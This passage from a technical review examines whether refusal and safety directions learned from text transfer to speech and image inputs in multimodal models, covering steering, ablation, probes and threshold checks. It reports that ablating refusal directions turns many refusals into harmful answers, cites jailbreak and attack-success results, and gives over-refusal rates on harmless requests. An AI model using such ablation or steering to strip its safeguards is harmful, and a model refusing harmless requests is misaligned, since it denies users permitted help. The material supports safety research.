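Lin and colleagues conclude that both vectors amount to noise and that speech activations are unsuitable for steering. The sign of the harmful-to-safe vector is a simpler explanation for its failure. Arditi and colleagues induced refusals by adding the harmful average minus the harmless average. The harmful-to-safe vector is the reverse, so adding it makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. In the six-prompt example, the vector would be (−3, −4), which moves Harmful B from (5, 4) to (2, 0), where Harmless B lies.

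The size and consistency of the effect also suggest that the vector isn't noise. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the published figures imply that it cut refusals of harmful recordings from 44% to 2%. Qwen2-Audio's score on AirBench, a test of general audio ability, fell only from 7.43 to 7.32 out of 10. The comparison lacks the random control that would settle the question.

Foo and Lee tried the opposite sign. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless vector from speech and added it at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni while the model processed harmless recordings. This pushed the model towards refusal, raising the refusal margin by 7.24, whereas random directions lowered it by 0.24.

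The sign doesn't explain why the compliance-to-refusal vector failed. The vector points towards refusal by construction, but it still raised attack success in four of the five models. This may be because a model's decision to refuse depends partly on the subject of the question, so the vector mixes refusal with subject matter. One of the two groups of recordings averaged to make the vector may also be very small. Kimi-Audio answered only about 16% of the harmful test questions. If it answered a similar share of the 100 questions used for the vector, one of its two averages came from about 16 recordings.

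### Why the plots don't explain the failure

Lin and colleagues base their explanation on t-SNE plots, which arrange activations on a page so that close neighbours stay together. In the text plots, harmful and harmless questions overlap in early layers and separate in the middle ones, while in the speech plots they are separate in every layer. Lin and colleagues infer that harmful and harmless speech share no region through which a vector could move an activation.

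Such plots can distort distances, and even a real separation wouldn't prevent steering. In the six-prompt example, harmful and harmless prompts are completely separate, and shifting one group by the difference of means still moves it onto the other. Lin and colleagues themselves regard the separation in the middle layers as a sign that steering should work for text.

They also report centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations are arranged internally. Between harmful questions and their harmless counterparts, it is 0.67 for text and 0.06 for speech. But CKA subtracts each set's average before comparing them, so it does not measure the difference between the averages, which is the steering vector. If every harmful recording differed from its harmless counterpart by the same vector, CKA would be 1, however long that vector was.

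The low CKA for speech suggests that the difference varies a lot from pair to pair. If so, a single vector would describe it less well than in text. That is a reason to expect weak steering, but not a large effect in the wrong direction.

### The refusal vector in SARSteer

SARSteer keeps the recording fixed and changes the written instruction that goes with it. Let $a$ be a harmful recording, $t$ the usual instruction to answer the question in the audio, and $p$ a refusal sentence, "I cannot assist with that." If $x(a,t)$ is the activation at the last token, the vector is

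$$v=\operatorname{mean}_a\,x(a,\,t+p)-\operatorname{mean}_a\,x(a,\,t)$$

Both averages use the same recordings, so the voices and questions largely cancel. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary tasks, pairing one pool of recordings with instructions to transcribe them or to do something else.

Lin and colleagues call their vector text-derived, but it differs from a usual text direction in two ways. Computing it requires harmful recordings, as OmniSteer's shared direction does, and it captures the effect of a refusal sentence instead of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Its success shows that written words can supply a useful refusal signal for speech, but it doesn't show whether a direction estimated only from written prompts would work.

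To limit over-refusal, SARSteer then removes the main directions of variation among harmless inputs. Lin and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the activations for 100 harmless recordings, which finds the directions along which they vary most. They put the top ten into a matrix $U$ and subtract the vector's components along them:

$$v_\perp = v-UU^{\top}v$$

If harmless activations varied mainly in the first of two entries, a vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). SARSteer has no gate like the one in MARS, so it adds the resulting vector to harmful and harmless inputs alike. Lin and colleagues argue that refusal of harmless inputs depends mainly on the directions they removed, so the remaining vector should hardly affect whether the model refuses those inputs. But principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the directions that affect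 refusal.

The results give the method some support. Lin and colleagues report a balanced score, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused. It rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. Without the removal step, attack success was similar but the balanced score was lower. Among the newer models, the score rose from 71.8% to 80.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni, but fell from 95.3% to 94.0% in Qwen3-Omni and from 71.4% to 69.2% in Voxtral. None of these three refused more than 1.6% of harmless requests.

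Lin and colleagues also report that principal component analysis outperforms a simpler way of removing what harmless inputs have in common. But the published formula for the simpler method subtracts a multiple of the original vector from itself, which can change only the vector's length or sign. The comparison is therefore between SARSteer and a rescaled version of the original vector.

### A text direction inside an audio model

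Foo and Lee tested transfer from text to speech. They took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as how security teams contain malware. They converted all the prompts to speech with a synthetic voice. To check that the directions weren't specific to particular kinds of harm, they estimated them on ten categories and tested them on the other four, which contained 238 pairs.

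They studied five models that attach a speech front end to a language model: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. In each, they ablated a harmful–harmless direction at one place at a time to test where refusal causally depends on it. The table shows how this changed the refusal margin for harmful recordings in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers.

| Place of ablation | Change in refusal margin |
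|---|---|
| Projector | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02 at any of these places. At layer 16, ablating the direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, and restoring each prompt's original score along it recovered 95% of the loss. When Foo and Lee left out one category at a time instead of four, the change at layer 16 was −7.53.

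Ablating the direction at the projector had almost no effect, and even removing 16 directions there changed the margin by only 0.14. Setting the encoder's output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 recordings, so the margin still depends on the audio. But refusal depends much more on the direction in the middle and later layers of the language model than on any direction tested at the projector. The other four models showed the same broad pattern, which fits the idea that audio models inherit refusal from their language models.

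Foo and Lee then gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5-Omni's language model as text and estimated a second direction at layer 16. Ablating this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 times the effect of ablating the audio direction. On written prompts, ablating the audio direction had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76.

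The observed effect was 99%, more than the cosine of 0.76 between the two directions would suggest. If refusal depended only on the activations' component along the audio direction, ablating the other direction would remove about 0.76², or 58%, of that component. As with the emotion vectors for text and images, the two directions probably share most of what influences the output and differ mainly in parts that don't.

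This is strong evidence that the audio model uses the text direction, but it leaves three of the four senses of validity untested. Foo and Lee don't report how well scores along the text direction separate harmful from harmless speech, whether a threshold set on text still works, or whether adding the text direction increases refusals. The 0.99 can't reveal a modality shift, because it comes from comparing two directions on the same recordings. If speech lowered every score by 3, as images do in Case A, the two directions could still match in this test while the text threshold missed most harmful requests.

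### Decodable at layer 8, used later

In Qwen2.5-Omni, scores along the audio direction separated harmful from harmless speech with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every language-model layer Foo and Lee tested. These layers included layer 8, where ablating the direction had about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. A detector could therefore use layer 8's direction to distinguish harmful from harmless speech, even though refusal barely depends on that direction alone.

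One possible reason is that later layers can rebuild what ablation removes, which is why Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer. An activation may contain several signs that a request is harmful, and other token positions contain more, so if one direction is erased only at layer 8, later layers could rebuild it from the signs that remain.

Foo and Lee tested whether later layers repair the damage by ablating layers 8 to 15 together, using each layer's own direction. The margin fell by 6.01, which is 85% of the drop from ablating layer 16 alone. This is consistent with repair by later layers, but layers 14 and 15 already had large effects on their own, so a test limited to layers 8 to 13 would be more informative.

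AUROC was almost perfect at every layer tested, so developers can't use it to identify the layers where refusal depends on the direction. Choosing a layer for steering requires an intervention, at least on text.

### Similar margins, different answers

A change in the refusal margin doesn't always change the reply. Foo and Lee let the models write full answers after ablation and used a classifier to count how many refusals had become harmful answers. The table shows the four models they tested on held-out categories. In the fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, 24% of refusals became harmful answers.

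| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.9 | −7.1 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.1 | −5.6 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.1 | −7.7 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.2 | −6.0 | 0% |

The starting margin probably explains part of the pattern. Adding the average change to it puts Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral below zero, where a model leans towards answering, and leaves the other two above zero. This is a rough guide because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. The starting margin also can't explain everything, since Voxtral ends up further below zero than Qwen2.5-Omni but fewer of its refusals changed.

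The margin depends only on the first token of the reply, and a model can open with a word typical of an answer and still decline. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the label given to the full reply in 81% of 180 cases, and in 97% of the cases where the margin was above 3 or below -3. The 0.99 for the text direction is also based on the margin, and Foo and Lee don't report how often ablating that direction changed the written answers.

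### Harmless prompts with a different form

The harmful prompts are phrased as natural commands, while the harmless ones come from a fixed set of templates, so a difference of means captures the difference in phrasing as well as the difference in harm. When Foo and Lee estimated the direction again using natural harmless questions from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, the effect at layer 16 shrank by about three quarters, from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still far larger than the effect at layer 8, which was −0.03.

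The remaining effect is modest. As a further control, Foo and Lee computed directions between groups of harmless prompts, which don't differ in harm. Ablating these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight cases, slightly more than ablating the new harmful–harmless direction did. In tests with two other synthetic voices, ablating the original kind of direction also lowered the margin for harmless XSTest questions by about 2.9, compared with 6.8 and 7.6 for harmful ones. Foo and Lee therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal and don't claim that it measures harm alone.

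The difference in form could also inflate the transfer result. The templates have the same wording whether the model reads or hears them, so text and audio directions that both encode the template would agree for a reason unrelated to safety. Repeating the transfer test with XSTest questions would show how much of the 0.99 remains.

A test with paraphrased recordings rules out one simple version of this concern, that the direction depends on exact wording. Foo and Lee rewrote 47 prompts to share few words with the originals, and ablation had 75% as much effect on the paraphrased recordings as on the original ones. However, a paraphrased command may still look more like a command than a template.

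### Internal transcription

All the recordings are word-for-word readings of written prompts. If an audio model converts speech into an internal transcript, a text direction would act on something very close to text. DeSTA2.5 receives a written transcript along with the audio. For the other models, the evidence for an internal transcript comes from research outside safety.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribe the recording and then pass the text to the same language model. Ultravox behaved much like its pipeline. When both misclassified the topic of a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio matched its pipeline less closely, so the transcription explanation may not apply equally to all models.

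Billa also looked for words inside the models by applying their final text-prediction step to activations from earlier layers. In Ultravox, 34% of the tokens found this way at the last layer appeared in the true transcript, while Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%.

To test whether the models depend on this text, Billa erased the directions that predict it. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. However, random guessing among the four news topics would be right about a quarter of the time, so the models must have stopped producing usable answers. The erasure continued while they generated their replies, so it may have damaged their ability to write in addition to their internal transcript.

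Speech language models can transcribe speech internally even without training in speech recognition. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained to predict sequences that switch between speech and text. In one model based on Llama, the spoken word was among the ten most likely text tokens in at least one layer for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural speech. The text appeared mainly in the middle layers.

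In models that Sternberg and colleagues trained themselves, the rate was 49% when they started from a pretrained text model and trained on mixed sequences, about 4% without the mixed sequences, and about 2% without the pretraining. An audio model built from a text model is therefore a better candidate for transfer than one trained from scratch, though the type of speech training also matters.

If transcription explains Foo and Lee's result, the modality shift may be small in the layers that drive refusal. That would also help explain why vision-language models refuse harmful text in an image more often than a picture of the same harm. But transcription would limit what a text direction can detect, because a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, age and surroundings.

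### Tone, other sounds and human voices

Recordings in which the danger isn't in the words would test this limit. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models refuse openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. They then tested requests that are risky only because of who is speaking, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but took the voice into account in only 0.5% of its answers to such requests.

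The main problem in the stronger models is that information about the speaker is available but has little influence on the response, as at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemini 3 Pro responded to the child's voice with a warning or a refusal in 39.5% of cases, and in 85.0% when the prompt also stated that the speaker was a child. Comparing scores along a text direction for the spoken cue and the written one would show whether the direction detects the voice at all. Training may close some of the gap, since *ParaBridge* (2026) describes an adapted model that responds to children's voices and emotional speech, which the original model largely ignored.

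Tone can also change whether a model refuses, even when the words stay the same. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of harmless but risky-sounding requests in a neutral voice and 44.5% in a happy one. In Gemini 2.5, the happy voice raised the rate slightly, from 65.8% to 68.5%. A threshold set on text, or on one synthetic voice, could therefore produce different error rates for different speakers. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that emotional speech scored lower than neutral speech along a refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio, but presents the analysis as exploratory.

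Sounds without speech would be a stricter test, because there are no words to transcribe. *AudioGuard* (2026) includes recordings of gunfire, crashes and people in distress, and its purpose-built detector identified the type of risk with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3. None of these studies tests whether a text direction also separates such sounds from ordinary ones. If it did, transcription couldn't be the whole explanation for transfer.

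Foo and Lee repeated their comparison of layer 16 and the projector with three other synthetic voices, but not with human speakers. Other studies suggest that the synthetic voice itself may be a minor problem. When three adults re-recorded some of the VoxSafeBench scripts, average results changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which studied whether models give in to a user's mistaken opinion, found similarly small differences on 100 maths questions. Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer on speech with accents, emphasis and laughter, but the undefended model answered only 1.5% of those harmful requests, so any effect would have been hard to see.

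People reading a script still produce clean, fluent speech. Natural recordings would add hesitations, interruptions and background noise, which make transcription harder. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points of accuracy on two text-based tasks, while a pipeline with a dedicated transcriber lost at most 4.2. A text direction that depends on an internal transcript would probably become less reliable under the same conditions.

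## How to detect that transfer has failed

A safety direction learned from text gives every image or recording a score, even if the score is unrelated to harm. Developers usually have many images or recordings but few labels for them, so they would like to detect a failed transfer from unlabelled inputs alone. No method can do this reliably without further assumptions.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

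Suppose the scores of unlabelled photographs form two humps of equal size, centred on −1 and −5, as in Case A. The upper hump might contain the harmful requests, in which case moving the threshold to −3 gives 98% accuracy. Or the upper hump might contain indoor scenes and the lower one outdoor scenes, with harmful requests making up half of each. AUROC is then 0.5, and no threshold does better than guessing. The scores are the same under both explanations, so you can't tell which is right from the scores alone.

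Using the full activations doesn't help. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution is not enough, in general, to work out a classifier's accuracy on the target. The developer also needs an assumption that fixes the probability of each label at every target input. More unlabelled images would show more precisely where activations fall, but not which images are harmful.

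Setting a threshold has the same problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that may return several labels when unsure, but must include the correct one for a fixed share of the examples in each class. It constructs two target distributions that look identical without labels but need different thresholds. A rule that meets the requirement on both must return more labels than necessary on one of them.

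### What extra assumptions buy

A developer can compute the error on the target under covariate shift, where the labeling rule stays the same, or under label shift, where the share of harmful inputs changes. Garg and colleagues show that this requires knowing which of the two applies.

Label shift and covariate shift can give very different results for the same image scores. Half the text prompts are harmful, and the threshold is 0. Suppose 99% of image scores follow the lower hump of the text scores, centred on −2, and 1% follow the upper hump, centred on +2. Under label shift, 1% of the images are harmful and the detector misses about 2% of those. Under covariate shift, an image scoring just below 0 is nearly as likely to be harmful as a prompt with the same score, and many more images than prompts score there. About 4.4% of the images are harmful in this case, and the detector misses 39%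 of them.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the labels and those few, stays fixed. If the remaining features differ enough between classes, the unlabelled target data determine the labels' distribution. The assumption suits a table of customer records in which only the region and the rate of cancellations have changed. It is hard to defend for activations, because switching from text to an image probably changes most of the 4,096 entries.

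#### A learner that may reject the target

Another approach lets the algorithm decline to give an answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the target must be low. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must accept. (Both requirements hold with high probability.)

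One test compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the source and target inputs, and rejects if any differ too much. Another counts the target inputs on which classifiers that fit the source data almost equally well disagree, and accepts if there are few.

These tests replace an unverifiable assumption about the distance between distributions with something a developer can measure, but they don't remove the joint error λ from the divergence bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that any error such a learner can guarantee must grow with λ. Suppose images lower every score by 8, which puts the humps at −6 and −10. Thresholds that fit the text lie close to 0, where almost no image scores, so the second test accepts even though the detector misses every harmful image. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless here because λ is about 0.5.

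The moment test would reject these images, but it would also reject images whose shift is at right angles to the text direction, where the detector works perfectly. Testing full activations is impractical because the sample size in the efficient algorithm for linear classifiers through the origin grows with $d^4$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. For 4,096 entries, $d^4$ is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The efficient algorithms for linear classifiers also assume that the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, rejecting a whole target set is computationally as hard as rejecting inputs one at a time, and both are intractable even for linear classifiers.

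### Six checks with labelled images

To find out whether a text direction works on photographs, a developer has to label some photographs. Han and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number. A developer needs 86 labelled examples per class to set a threshold for each of two classes that covers at least 95% of that class, with 95% confidence in both. With 86, the threshold for the harmful class is the lowest score among the harmful examples, which may flag many harmless images. With fewer, the only safe rule is to flag every image.

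The labelled harmful and harmless images should match in subject, style and accompanying words. Each check also needs a text result for comparison. The checks below start with the activations and end with the model's answers, because the earlier results show how to interpret the later ones.

**Training a classifier on the images** tests whether the harm is encoded at all. If a linear classifier trained on labelled image activations can't separate harmful from harmless images it wasn't trained on, no single direction at that layer will, and the developer should try other layers before concluding that the model doesn't encode the harm. With only 100 images per class, accuracy on the training images is uninformative, so the developer has to test on held-out images.

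A shuffled-label control helps catch mistakes in the procedure. The developer assigns the labels at random, repeats the training and expects chance performance on held-out data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a two-way task, while those trained on the true labels scored at least 0.9997. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which introduced selectivity, the real classifier's score minus the control's.

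Plain shuffling doesn't detect shortcuts, because it also breaks the shortcut's link to the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a better control for a case where a state's position in the text could give away the answer. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so position remains just as informative about the label. For images, the developer could shuffle labels within each source collection. If every harmful image comes from one collection and every harmless one from another, this leaves the labels unchanged and selectivity is zero, which is correct because nothing in such data distinguishes harm from origin.

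A classifier that passes these controls doesn't show that the text direction is right or that the model uses the information the classifier detects. In Qwen2.5-Omni, information about harm was readable at layer 8, but refusal barely depended on that information at that layer.

Comparing the AUROC of the text score with that of an image-trained classifier can show how transfer has failed. If the classifier ranks images well and the text score doesn't, the contrast has probably rotated. If both rank them badly, the problem lies in the activations. A text-score AUROC well below 0.5 means the order has reversed. AUROC can't detect a shift common to all images, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

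**Counting errors at the text threshold,** separately for harmful and harmless images, detects the shift that AUROC misses. It can't distinguish a shift from a poor ranking, so it has to follow the second check. Zhang and colleagues' audit of safety benchmarks set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless inputs on one benchmark and applied them to another, where they flagged between 1.7% and 79.5% of harmless inputs. Resetting the thresholds with labelled harmless examples brought this back to about 5%, but the classifiers then caught only 6% to 14% of hazards, a failure that checking false alarms alone would have missed. Even the best possible threshold caught no more than 15%, compared with 34% to 89% for classifiers trained on the second benchmark.

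**A random baseline can show whether the text and image directions are closer than chance.** Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured cosines of 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and a refusal-like direction in Qwen3-4B, which matches the formula. If the formula is the right baseline, a cosine of 0.2 between the text and image directions is very unlikely to arise by chance.

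Unrelated directions often have a higher cosine than the number of dimensions would suggest, because activations don't vary equally in every direction. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between the raw activations of random inputs. A difference of means cancels the component they all share, but the remaining variation may still be concentrated in a few directions. If most of it lies in 50 directions, unrelated differences typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) avoids the formula by computing its baseline from randomly paired examples. The equivalent here is to shuffle the image labels many times, compute a difference of means each time, and record its cosine with the text direction.

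Small samples cause the opposite error: they make matching directions look different. Suppose the true image direction has length 4 and matches the text direction exactly, and activations have 4,096 independent entries, each with a variance of 1. With 100 images per class, sampling noise adds a random vector of length about 9 to the estimate, and the measured cosine is only about 0.4. The fair baseline is the cosine between the text direction and a second text direction estimated from 100 new prompts per class.

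A cosine above the baseline shows that the two directions share a component, but not whether that component is the one that matters for detection or steering. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that further training of a text model turned the safety direction by up to 35 degrees, but classifiers trained on the original model ranked harmful requests about as well as before.

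**Steering compared with random controls.** The developer adds the text vector while the model processes harmful images, and compares the effect with that of several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. The earlier checks can't replace this one, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart a vector's two classes were and how well the vector steered.

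A model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal length can disturb it by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore uses three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors scaled to disrupt answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. On the paper's scale, the real vectors changed behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. Strength needs a limit too, because in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one of three random directions also suppressed many refusals once the added vector was longer than the activation.

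If steering has no effect at one strength, that strength may just be wrong for images, so the developer should try a range of strengths. A vector that steers well can still be a poor detector.

**Evaluators should read full answers, including those to harmless requests.** The audit by Yin and colleagues showed that searching for refusal phrases or measuring a first-token margin can misclassify a model's response. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* found that extra training could make a model refuse and then attempt the task anyway, and it records these mixed responses separately. Answers to harmless requests show whether the vector makes the model refuse indiscriminately. These requests should include the kinds of questions users ask, since captioning requests alone did not reveal the harm steering did to Qwen3.5. Reading answers still can't detect failures that are rare or that occur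 only with requests outside the test set.

### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a developer tests a direction learned from text on 100 harmful and 100 harmless photographs, each paired with neutral wording, and on the same number of text prompts.

| Measurement | Text | Images | 95% interval for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a classifier trained on the same modality | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.97 |
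| The same with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.43–0.59 |
| AUROC of the text score | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Harmful inputs caught at the text threshold | 92% | 38% | 29–48% |
| Harmless inputs flagged at the text threshold | 8% | 2% | 1–7% |
| Harmful requests refused, no steering | 88% | 41% | 32–51% |
| Harmful requests refused, random vector | 88% | 42% | 33–52% |
| Harmful requests refused, text vector | 99% | 78% | 69–85% |
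| The same, excluding refusals that go on to help | 99% | 69% | 59–77% |
| Harmless requests refused, no steering | 2% | 3% | 1–8% |
| Harmless requests refused, text vector | 6% | 14% | 9–22% |

The cosine between the text and image directions is 0.22. With shuffled labels, the cosine is within 0.06 of zero. A second text direction, computed from 100 new prompts per class, has a cosine of 0.45 with the first.

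The model encodes harm in images, since the classifier trained on images reaches 0.93 while its control is at chance. The text score ranks images almost as well, so the low cosine similarity between the text and image directions is not a concern. Even two text directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.45. The failure is in the threshold, at which the detector misses 62% of harmful images.

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the error rates show how far each class moved. The average harmful score fell from 1.4 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.3 below it, and the average harmless score fell from 1.4 below to 2.1 below. Most of the problem is therefore a downward shift, averaging about 1.2 standard deviations across the two classes, but the gap between them also shrank from 2.8 to 1.8.

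Lowering the threshold by 1.2 would catch 82% of harmful images and flag 18% of harmless ones. A threshold that kept false alarms at 8%, the rate seen on text, would catch 65% of harmful images, up from 38% with the original threshold. A direction trained on the images would catch about 75% at the same false alarm rate, so replacing the direction would help less than moving the threshold.

Steering has transferred, since the text vector raised refusals by 37 points and the random vector by 1. But in 9 of the 78 refusals, the model went on to give the requested help, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 14%. The developer could try a lower strength or steer the model only on images that score above the corrected threshold.

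#### How much 100 examples can show

The intervals for percentages are Wilson intervals, which stay accurate near 0% and 100%. With 100 examples, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with true rates from 40% to 60%, and an observed rate of 0% is compatible with true rates up to 3.7%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples. The intervals for AUROC use a standard large-sample formula.

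This is enough to establish the main diagnosis. The intervals for the share of harmful inputs caught are far apart (85% to 96% on text, 29% to 48% on images), and the drop in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.90 is about three times its standard error. It isn't enough to show that the image-trained classifier (0.93) is better than the text score (0.90), because their intervals overlap. Comparing the two on the same images would be a more sensitive test.

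A hundred harmless images are also too few to estimate precisely how many false alarms a large service would produce. If it received a million harmless images a day, the interval for the observed 2% false-alarm rate would run from about 5,500 to 70,000 false alarms a day. All these figures assume independent examples, so ten questions about one photograph don't count as ten examples.

### Three signals that mislead

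#### A classifier that separates text from images

The divergence bounds showed that such a classifier can be nearly perfect even when the text direction works, and no better than chance even when harmful and harmless images have swapped places. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a test meant to detect only the shifts that damage a classifier, but, as the title indicates, the test assumes that the label rule hasn't changed.

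#### The detector's confidence

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers to detect toxic online comments from the activations of two Qwen models. They added artificial drift to the activations to imitate a model update, but did not retrain the classifiers. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the wrong decisions.

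Sahoo and colleagues describe the drift as a rotation of about 1 degree, but their noise rotates the activation by about 31 degrees. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 entries has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the activation. They also report that adding one small fixed vector to every activation reduced AUROC to near chance. Shifting every activation by the same vector should barely change how the detector ranks them, so something else in the experiment may have contributed. The study is therefore weak evidence about how easily detectors break, and it tested neither images nor speech.

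The conclusion about confidence doesn't depend on those details. A linear classifier's confidence measures distance from the threshold, and a shift can move inputs far across it. In Case A, a detector with perfectly calibrated confidence on text would average 97.7% confidence on text and 95.8% on images, while its accuracy fell from 98% to 58%.

#### High accuracy on a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues audited five public benchmarks and found that each had a shortcut that revealed labels without requiring both the image and the words.

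How researchers split the data can create another shortcut. MSSBench is a benchmark that asks several questions about each photograph, so when the data was split by question, 58.5% of the records had an image that also appeared in training. Looking up the file size in bytes was then enough to recover every held-out label. A classifier on Qwen3-VL caught 88% of hazards with this split, but only 30% when the test images were new.

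High accuracy, even on a well-designed test, may not show that a model combined the picture and the words. Zhang and colleagues repeated their four-way control with classifiers given separate activations for the picture and the words, which the model had never processed together. These classifiers did almost as well as the originals. They ranked the unsafe case first in 93% of groups for Qwen3-VL, compared with 96% for the originals, and in 86% for SmolVLM2, compared with 93%. Most of the original accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model combined the two inputs.

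These problems affect how to interpret results from published detectors. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scores inputs by how strongly activations in selected layers point towards refusal words such as "sorry". With LLaVA, its AUROC is 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench but 0.868 on XSTest, a text benchmark in which many harmless prompts sound harmful. Zhang and colleagues note that the evaluation didn't use opposite requests about the same image or report results at a low false-alarm rate. The high score on MM-SafetyBench therefore can't rule out that the detector relies on a shortcut, although these omissions don't show that it does.

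Tests on new datasets are more informative than tests on data like the training set. *False Sense of Security* reports that classifiers for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set. Their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets in the same modality.

### Estimating error without labels

Labelled tests are expensive to repeat, so a developer may want to estimate the error rate between them without new labels. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. The share of target inputs below that threshold is then the estimated error rate on the target data. In tests on corrupted images, new versions of datasets and unfamiliar subgroups, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as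 those of earlier methods.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works when confidence falls roughly in line with accuracy, but a change of modality can lower accuracy without lowering confidence to match. On text, the detector's error is 2.3%, and the least confident 2.3% of prompts score within about 0.2 of the detector's threshold. ATC then estimates the error on images as the share that score that close. In Case A that share is 5%, while the true error is 42%. In Case B, where the two classes move closer together, ATC estimates 14% and the true error is 31%. Both estimates are too low, and the larger miss is in Case A, which would be the easier failure to repair.

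Some other methods measure how often several classifiers agree, but agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong, according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). Text directions estimated from different prompt sets would all share the same modality shift, so they would make the same mistakes and still agree. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports estimates 30% to 70% better than earlier methods on several kinds of shift, but it assumes that the shift is sparse in order to identify the cause of a change.

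A more promising option is to carry labels over from text. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how inputs become features, and applies both to labelled reference data to estimate current performance. For speech, a developer can apply the second kind of change directly by having a synthesiser read labelled prompts aloud. The recordings keep the prompts' labels, so the developer can run all six checks on them. This assumes that real speakers shift the activations as the synthetic voice does, which the developer can test on a small labelled set of natural recordings.

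Text prompts convert less faithfully to images. Rendering a prompt as an image of text preserves its label, but tests only how the model responds to written words. A generated picture of the same request may not show the harm, so someone still has to check each picture.
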